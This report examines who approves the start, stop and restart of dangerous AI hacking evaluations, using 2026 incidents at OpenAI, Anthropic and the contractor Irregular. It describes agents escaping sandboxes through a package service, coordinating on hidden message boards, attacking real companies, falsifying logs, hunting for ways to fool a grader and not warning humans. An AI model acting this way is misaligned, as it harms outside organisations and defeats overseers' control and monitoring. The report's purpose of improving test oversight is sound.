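# Who approves the start of a dangerous AI evaluation, and on what evidence

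## What a start authorisation decides

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests themselves and through outside organisations, and use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what protections. In the summer of 2026, the developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models under test had acted against real organisations that had no part in the test. Such testing had previously looked fairly safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a hacking test built from fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", since nothing inside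 it is real.

Before the first run of each of those tests, somebody decided to let it begin. That decision is the start authorisation. It covers one evaluation session, which is a planned batch of test runs with a given model, environment, safeguards and tasks. If the testers change any of these, the authorisation no longer applies.

### Why the test is itself a hazard

AI companies release their models with protections. Anthropic's public models have classifiers, programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests. OpenAI adds standing instructions to the model and offers a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. A test with these protections in place would largely measure the protections, so testers work with reduced safeguards. They run the model without the filters, monitors or instructions that its public version has, so that they can see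 its full ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that seven companies stated an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

Testers remove more safeguards in some evaluations than in others. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. AISI switched off the developers' hacking filters and also left the models with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a capable human attacker would have internet access too.

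The parts that testers remove to measure a model are the ones that would have restrained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, on the hacking test in question, the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold once it ran with the public product's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic likewise judged that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and wrote of testing without them: "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

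Hacking tests can also encourage a model to get round its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. Many are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must obtain a hidden piece of text from a target system by whatever method it can find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such tests push models to be persistent and ingenious in getting round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

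### Four decisions

Releasing a model, starting a test, stopping it and restarting it are separate decisions, though they are easily confused. Company policies deal mostly with release. METR found nine elements common to these policies, including conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and rules on how often evaluations must take place. The policies oblige companies to test, but none of the nine elements covers the conditions under which an evaluation may begin.

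A release decision can draw on test results, but a start authorisation comes when the least is known about the model. Anthropic remarks that developers test a model before release because they do not yet know what it can do. Whoever signs can judge the set-up but cannot assume that the model is too weak to cause harm, since the session is meant to find that out.

Stop authority is the power to halt a session that is already running. Whoever holds it has to decide within minutes and on partial evidence. Failing to halt when necessary may injure members of the public, which is much worse than wasting some computing time on a needless halt. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

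Restart approval allows a halted session or class of sessions to resume. The approver needs both a repair and an explanation of what went wrong, because the halted session has produced evidence of a problem with its set-up. Of the approvals, this is the one most easily treated as a repair job, with tests resuming once the broken service works again. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, followed a restart. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

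### What the signer can know beforehand

The 2026 cases depend on evidence about five things: containment, the model's tendency to go outside the test's scope, the quality of the tasks, monitoring with the means to stop the test, and earlier incidents. Scope means the targets, actions and network connections that the test permits.

Containment is the most concrete of these, because someone can check which connections the sandbox allows. Anthropic and its testing contractor both wrongly believed that their test machines had no internet access. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model itself analyse the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People should supervise this closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Such checks can still miss flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated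 its sandbox, but its agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages.

Developers have had little evidence to offer about a model's propensity to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour as severe as it later found. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task that cannot be solved within its scope, to see what a model does when it is stuck. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic found unauthorised access to real systems in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The models, tasks and network settings all differed, so a signer has no good reason to apply either rate to a new model.

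Task quality affects safety because a model that cannot find the permitted route may look for another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, so the evidence to ask for is a working solution that stays in scope. This won't remove the problem entirely, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

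Monitoring is of little use to a signer unless a person or program can act on it in time. AISI learned of its incident afterwards, from general security monitoring. OpenAI had programs that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI had already improved the monitoring in light of the incident.

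The history of earlier incidents takes very little effort to collect but is easily lost. An OpenAI team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what those messages meant. AISI relied on an outdated judgement. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that choice quickly enough.

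### A plain staged gate

A gate is a point at which work stops until someone has shown that stated conditions hold. The sign-off function is the person or body whose approval the gate requires. A named person, called the risk owner here, has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the planned protections are in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division of labour for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer writes it, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker decides. A simple gate for an evaluation session would repeat that division at five stages.

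| Stage | Who proposes | Who checks | What the risk owner accepts | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and scope | Evaluation team | Sign-off function: does the question need these reduced safeguards? | The purpose and the worst plausible outcome, in principle | Signed plan naming model version, environment, missing safeguards, tasks and scope |
| Check of the environment | Builders of the sandbox, who declare it ready | Security staff who did not build it | Known flaws that nobody will fix before the start | Dated test report on the exact configuration |
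| Pilot runs | Evaluation team | Sign-off function, which reads every transcript | The risk of the pilot alone | Transcripts, scope violations, result of a practice stop |
| Full session | Evaluation team | Sign-off function, which compares the plan with the reports so far | The risk of the whole session | Start authorisation, with its limits and the names of those who hold stop authority |
| Close-out | Evaluation team | A reviewer from outside the team | Whatever the session leaves behind, such as stray accounts or files | Incident list, which goes into the next proposal |

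The pilot is a small evaluation session and needs its own, narrower start authorisation. Stop authority has no column because stopping should not wait for a proposal. Whoever is on watch holds that authority and can use it without asking the risk owner. Buhl and colleagues note that the reviewer and decision-maker are sometimes the same body, such as a regulator. If the proposer also does the checking, little independent control over the start remains.

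### Degrees of independence

The body that approves a start is independent if it neither runs the test nor benefits from the test starting on time. Few existing bodies fully meet both conditions.

Another team in the same company has the closest access to the evaluation setup. It can read raw logs and inspect a configuration the same afternoon, but it shares an employer, and usually a launch date, with the people it checks. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders that makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A board-level body, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is further removed from the launch schedule. But it can hardly examine the network settings of each session, so it depends on what the staff show it.

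An outside organisation has no stake in the product, but it may depend on the developer in other ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that outside evaluators work under contract to the companies they assess, that the companies generally set the conditions of testing, and that no independent regulator checks whether the test environment is safe. A California legislator behind new laws on AI auditors raised the same conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The developer can also limit what outsiders see. When OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face breach, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked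 Hugging Face* (2026). That review took place after the breach, but a company could limit a sign-off before a test in the same way.

Being outside the company is not enough to meet the definition either. A contractor that builds the environment and runs the test does not meet it, and AISI would not if the team running a session also approved that session. An engineer in another department who has real power to refuse may well be the better check.

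### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to run an unreleased model 500 times, ten times on each of 50 hacking tasks, with its classifiers off. The head of the evaluation team writes a proposal that lists the target machines and includes an instruction to the model not to connect to anything else. A security lead from another department, who holds the sign-off role, removes a request for internet access because the testers wanted it only to download software. The vice-president for research, as risk owner, agrees in principle.

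While checking the environment, a security engineer finds that the server supplying software packages can itself reach the internet, and replaces it with a fixed copy of the packages. The model then spends a supervised day trying to break out of the sandbox, and fails. Three tasks turn out to have no working solution, and the team repairs them.

Twenty pilot runs follow, separate from the 500, and all of them stay in scope. This is weak evidence that the full session will too. If the model leaves scope once in 200 runs on average, the chance of a clean pilot is 0.995^20, about 90%, but the chance of at least one violation in the full session is 1 − 0.995^500, about 92%. At 95% confidence, twenty clean runs rule out only rates above roughly 14%. These calculations also assume that the runs do not affect one another, an assumption that failed at AISI, where one agent left accounts and instructions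 that later agents found and used. The vice-president therefore relies on the sealed network and the live monitor when signing the start authorisation, which covers only these 500 runs.

In run 312, the model finds a forgotten password and logs in to a neighbouring machine inside the sandbox. The monitor ends the run, and the engineer on watch halts the session. The team wants to delete the password and continue the same afternoon. The security lead refuses until someone has searched the other machines for passwords and reread the 311 earlier transcripts, which takes two days. The vice-president then approves a restart for the remaining 188 runs. At close-out, a reviewer from outside the team checks the logs, the vice-president accepts the one flaw still open, and the incident goes into the file for the next proposal. The scores go to the people who will decide on release.

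## OpenAI's restart of hacking tests in July 2026

The hacking test behind the Hugging Face breach was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, a model is given software with a specified weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack that retrieves a hidden piece of text. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on two models with reduced safeguards. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never meant to release.

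The agents had no direct connection to the internet, so they got the software packages they needed through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many of the agents used it through one shared login. Between late May and 20 July, OpenAI's staff had several occasions to stop this arrangement or let it continue. Most of what outsiders know about these occasions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

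### Late May: a team sees agents on the internet

The problem began in training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, and left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note there asking for someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the service.

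Around that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or report what it decided or whom it told. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team chose not to interfere, halt the work or report what it had seen to its superiors. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not have the information, so it does seem to have gone no further. It is less clear that anyone chose to let the work continue, because the team may have assumed that the problem was somebody else's responsibility.

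The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states more simply that OpenAI "knew in late May". One team did know, but that does not mean that the person who signs restart approvals knew. OpenAI did not require approval between the sighting and the next run, so work continued.

### 27 June: on-call staff let a session run

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym session exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and gave themselves administrator rights over it. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call response staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

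These people were fairly close to an independent check. They worked in incident response, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they ran the test or gained from its finishing on time. They had also understood much of what was happening, though they had apparently not discovered the administrator rights, since OpenAI mentions evidence of those only from 5 July. OpenAI does not say whether they had heard about the sightings in May.

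OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. It also doesn't make clear who received it, so the on-call staff may have had the authority to stop the test themselves or may have been advising someone who did. The agent's use of a package service to move around the company's network was outside the scope of its task, which was about one specified weakness in one target program. But hacking tests are supposed to produce hacking, so the responders may have taken network scanning as a sign that the test was working, and continued because they had traced the alert to a known test.

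The run went on for another week. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code inside the package service was on 29 June, two days after the advice. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the run was interrupted by accident late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down.

### 5 to 7 July: the repair and the restart

Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account, unauthorised add-on programs and altered settings, which together showed that somebody or something had administrator control. They took the service offline, kept its storage for examination and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could send. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and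 a half hours after OpenAI opened a security incident, according to its chronology. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, the same day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. The other detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by three outside researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They write that on 7 July "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments", but they do not name the person or body that approved it either. Outsiders cannot tell whether the approver came from research or from security, or whether anyone else checked the decision.

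On-call staff had identified the message board ten days before the restart, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of it. If those leaders approved the restart, or advised whoever did, the decision was based on an account that described a broken service and left out most of the agents' behaviour.

No published evidence shows that either of OpenAI's standing safety bodies took part in the decision to restart the tests. The company's report mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as reviewers of the later investigation and repairs. When OpenAI first disclosed the breach on 21 July, it said that the committee was overseeing its review of what had happened (OpenAI, 2026).

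Under the approval, according to Wijk and colleagues, researchers launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, many of them for days. Neither account describes a pilot before these experiments.

### 8 to 20 July: the breach and the stop

The times below are in UTC. They come from OpenAI's chronology, except for the first agents' start time, which the outside researchers worked out from the transcripts they received.

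| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt package service comes online |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the outside researchers' data start work |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents write to a new message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Last confirmed intrusion into Hugging Face |
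| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and fully blocks new launches |

The repaired service kept agents off the internet for just under 47 hours, and for most of that time the large new experiments had not begun. The first internet access came about three hours after the first traced agents.

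At Hugging Face, the agents used login details that users had left exposed on the web, along with weaknesses in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face ended this on 13 July by cutting off their access. OpenAI records no decision of its own about the session during those days. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but could not identify it.

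On 19 July, as on 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and staff traced it to ExploitGym. The alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so OpenAI did not find the Hugging Face breach by watching for it. The agents had gone much further than in June and had taken over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This time the responders stopped the runs, before they knew that another company had been a victim. OpenAI does not explain why the response differed, or whether the same people made the decision.

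By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI halted training and use of the research model itself. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had found still running with little traffic despite the earlier report.

### The evidence for a restart on 7 July

The repair provided some evidence about containment. OpenAI had blocked the route to administrator rights, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. This showed that particular requests no longer worked, but it was little evidence about the underlying fault, which was that agents supposedly cut off from the internet could send requests to a machine connected to it. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI's description of the environment, from 21 July, as "highly isolated",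 with network access limited to installing packages. Agents had used that access to get out in May and again in July.

Isolation between the agents was weak too. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so agents that shared it could notice one another's package requests before exchanging any messages. The rebuild erased the old message board, but agents on the new instance could still see traces of other agents, and within a day they had found another way to leave notes.

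Evidence that the model tended to act outside its assigned scope was a strong reason not to restart the tests quickly. Agents had just taken administrator control of a company service during a test that did not call for it. OpenAI had also trained the research model while agents had access to the message board and the internet, so wiping the service did not remove what the model had learned there. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that the model probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour because it led to a completed task. OpenAI could have sampled the same reasoning records before 7 July, but nobody thought the outage was a reason to examine the model as well as the software.

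The tasks were a further warning. The 198 that no model had ever solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, a never-solved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Difficulty alone might explain part of this pattern, since agents spend longer on hard tasks and have more time to look around. But some of the tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues estimate that nobody can exploit 30 to 40% of the target programs through the specified weakness. That is more than the share that no model had solved, so some recorded successes may have used unintended routes, although the estimate may be too high.

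A signer could have learned about this problem beforehand. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and a developer that keeps its old scores can list the tasks that no model has solved. Dropping all 198 would have made it harder to measure a stronger model's gains, which show up on tasks that earlier models failed. OpenAI could have set them aside until someone found a solution within scope, which is close to what Anthropic later required of its own tests. It could also have given the agents less time. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, and some had budgets far beyond anything it sells.

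Monitoring had not improved much since June. OpenAI's programs for reading models' reasoning still concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents. They would have found ample evidence of cheating in the hacking tests, because the agents wrote about it openly. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents tried to disguise their reasoning, though many intended to falsify the record of their actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the agents succeeded in falsifying the logged result of a command. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs. All the falsified results that the outside researchers found were small and obvious experiments, but anyone who expects to rely on action logs when approving a test would want to know whether the accounts conflict.

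People received the 27 June alert and traced it to the right test. Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, they would have had to stop the run if the alert had counted as severe. The means of stopping runs were also poor, and OpenAI started building tools that can halt every run of a given evaluation across the company only after the breach.

By 7 July, the incident file should have included three events involving the same package service: the internet access in late May, the alert on 27 June, and the administrator takeover that responders found on 5 July. Each could pass for a software fault on its own, but together they show that agents kept looking for a way out and shared what they found with one another.

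Even without that file, a small pilot might have given a warning. About 1,200 of some tens of thousands of agents joined the main message board, or between 1% and 12%. If the share was 1% and agents behaved independently, a pilot of 300 agents would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that would join (1 − 0.99^300). The true chance was probably lower, because agents did not behave independently and most joined a board that others had already started. But the first internet access came within hours, before the new board existed, so someone reading the pilot's network records might well have noticed it.

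### Whether unknown flaws defeat any checklist

A defender of the restart could reply that none of this would have helped. The agents got out in July through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about. An inspector can't check for a flaw that nobody has discovered, and a model good enough to be worth testing will find flaws that its testers missed.

The premise is largely true. OpenAI describes several previously unknown flaws in this one service, including two more that agents exploited after the restart. But that is a reason not to rely on the service at all. By 7 July, agents had already used it twice, first to reach the internet and then, a month later, to become administrators. After two failures in six weeks, it was reasonable to expect another flaw, even though nobody could have said what it would be.

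A signer can also ask what would happen if a given component failed, without knowing how it might fail. On 9 July, two agents, working separately, broke out of their sandboxes and took control of the host machines. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls, a second barrier, blocked it. It got out only through the package service, which had its own connection and no adequate barrier behind it. A signer who asked on 7 July what would happen if the package service failed would have found this gap.

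On 20 July OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the package service, and it later removed the service from the test environment. It could also have done this two weeks earlier, though staff would have had to prepare fixed copies of the packages that some tasks need. A shorter delay might also have been worthwhile, because OpenAI told JFrog about the June flaw only a day before the tests resumed and was relying on its own workaround. After the breach, ITPro reports, OpenAI promised strict controls to limit such testing while flaws are being patched.

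At least one of the flaws was already known. In the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, agents took over a machine through a recently published vulnerability that nobody had yet patched there. An ordinary security check could have caught it.

The objection is partly right. Every barrier may have an unknown flaw, and a more capable model will find more of them, so somebody has to accept some remaining risk or not run the test. The person who signs off can still limit the harm an escape could do, by controlling the number of agents, their time limits and whether someone watches the run. The events of 27 June are a harder problem for anyone who relies on checklists, because people who knew about the message board and the movement through the network still let the run continue. More information might not have changed their minds. A written rule, agreed before the start, that any use of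 the package service to reach other systems ends the session would have left them less room for judgement.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

The outside researchers reported mostly on the agents. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of those involved. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would examine how they got the answer, so they did not simply submit it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the calculated answers would have passed.

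This matters to whoever approves a session because the harm did not depend on an instruction to attack outsiders, or even on a correct belief about the test. Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found three to six that briefly considered it and none that did, so an approver cannot count on the agents to report one another.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its staff. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that, apart from cases they point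 out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some judgement calls with the aim of keeping companies willing to invite outsiders in.

The reviewers' first two visits show how much outside reviewers depend on what the company gives them. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later had about 285. They traced sampled messages back to their authors and found that even the larger set held only a minority of the agents' activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis, agreed, and invited them back to study a much fuller collection, which the reviewers estimate covered a little over 90% of activity on the main board. This collection was too large for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out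 that it misled them.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test itself. The effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The agreed period began on 26 June and included both the on-call advice and the restart, but the researchers saw only one transcript from before the service was wiped on 6 July. For the days between those dates, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

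None of the seven questions was about what anyone at OpenAI knew or decided. The public therefore has little beyond the company's own account of the late-May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. Mowshowitz complains that this account contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. State officials may be able to get more information. The Next Web reports that 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general has sent it a subpoena.

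## Tests run by an outside contractor on an unsealed network

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken out of a hacking test, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It stopped all its hacking evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The Claude models had used a connection that someone had left open in test environments built by another company, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed previously unknown flaws to get out.

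That company is Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv that tests AI models for their developers before release. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded it in 2023. It has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* Irregular builds a simulated network containing a target, and the developer supplies the attacking model. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also got out of Irregular's environments.

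### Seven weeks of disclosures

| Developer | Model | Real organisations reached | How the developer found out | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model; later also an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Three, and others in the Opus 4.6 incident | Its own search, from 23 July | 30 July; the Opus 4.6 incident after August |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
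| Meta | A Meta model | One company | Irregular told it in late July | First week of August |
| Google | Gemini | Three companies | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular then told its other customers. OpenAI (2026) does not name the model in its case. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI's post uses that name only for a separate incident at AISI. For Meta, the OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, records access to one company's system and no damage. Google's case came last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.

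Constantin dates all of the incidents to May, but Anthropic's account puts one in January and others from April onwards. Adding up the numbers of organisations in the table would overstate the total, because models from different developers attacked the same website. Irregular has never given a total. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked on 7 August whether other clients had the same problem, but a spokesperson would not go into details.

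A week later Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which The Record found added nothing to the earlier disclosures. Irregular said it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Irregular says it had told the developers concerned in late July. The August post gave readers no reason to suspect that a fourth developer was involved.

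Nobody noticed any of Anthropic's incidents as they happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. AI agents first searched the transcripts for Anthropic but missed the January incident. Staff found it in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

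### What the Claude models did

All of the Claude incidents took place in capture-the-flag tasks, and each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. It had trouble reaching its simulated target, then found a real company with the same name on the internet. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

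Mythos 5 found instructions inside the simulation that told new employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It created the package with hidden malicious code and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried to find money for a phone number, then used a free email provider instead. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

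The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely, but a working way for the model to abort seems easy to require before an evaluation starts.

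### What the prompt said and what the network allowed

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and OpenAI's model was told the same. In both companies' tests the connection was open, and no step before the first run established whether the model had internet access.

The false statement was itself harmful, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat an unfamiliar server as part of the exercise rather than as somebody's property. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic accepts that a truthful prompt might have changed what the models did. It also found that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope.

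The fictional company's name made matters worse. One of Irregular's scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and did a background check, but missed a little-known website with a matching address. The coincidence would have been harmless on a sealed network, but on an open one a model that got stuck could find a second target with the same name. Opus 4.7 identified this second target as a real company, but treated it as in scope because it was reachable and the name matched.

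Irregular gave the model the internal addresses of the simulated target, and most runs stayed there. In one case, a model went to a different site with a similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted publicly. Irregular now notes that someone can register a name after engineers write a test, so engineers need to check it again before each run. Test builders could also use web addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve for such purposes, though this would make the tests somewhat less realistic. A better name would not have prevented the malicious package or the scanning of the 9,000 targets.

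Checking the connection would have addressed all of these cases. Someone logs in to the test machine and tries to reach several outside addresses by different routes, and if any attempt succeeds the session does not start. This takes minutes. A pilot is a much weaker check here than it would have been for OpenAI in July. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, with independent runs, a pilot of 300 would have about a 3% chance of showing one:

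1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03

A 95% chance would take about 30,000 runs. The open connection, by contrast, was there whether or not a model used it.

Irregular also argues that monitoring such tests is hard, because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks and ordinary security tools flag nearly all of them. This is a fair point about reading transcripts but a less convincing one about network traffic, because any successful connection from a supposedly sealed network to an outside address is a fault. An alarm can detect such connections without anyone having to judge whether the model's behaviour was legitimate.

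### Who could have refused the start

The developer controlled the model, so it could have withheld access until it saw proof that the network was closed. The contractor, Irregular, controlled the environment and could have declined to run anything in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not describe anyone who had to approve the start, or a record that such a person would have signed.

The division of work made it easy for each side to rely on the other. Anthropic says its partners create tests and "assist in running" them, and it wrote the prompt and held the transcripts itself. OpenAI describes Irregular as running the tests. In Anthropic's case, the people who wrote that there was no internet access had not configured the network. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up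 and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the earlier process allowed the set-up to differ from what was assumed.

Neither Irregular nor the developers were independent, because both stood to gain from starting promptly. Irregular calls the developers its customers and typically delivers within 48 to 72 hours. In November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure for the incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. A contractor that stops to recheck its network risks delivering late to the company that pays it.

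There is a good case for giving the developer final approval, because it chooses to remove the safeguards and can end a session by cutting off the model. The case for the contractor is that it knows the environment and sees the same fault across several customers. After Anthropic reported the problem, only Irregular was in a position to know which other developers it affected. Having both companies sign the same form would probably not help, since each could assume that the other had checked. Giving them separate jobs would be safer. The contractor would supply a dated test of the network, and the developer would repeat the test from inside the environment before connecting its model.

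### What the companies said about blame

Anthropic described its first three incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It accepted that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections, watched the logs live or reviewed transcripts more thoroughly, and it promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI attributed its case to a misconfigured testing environment and did not mention a misunderstanding on its own side. It promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Meta confirmed that Irregular had been involved, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the three systems inadvertently.

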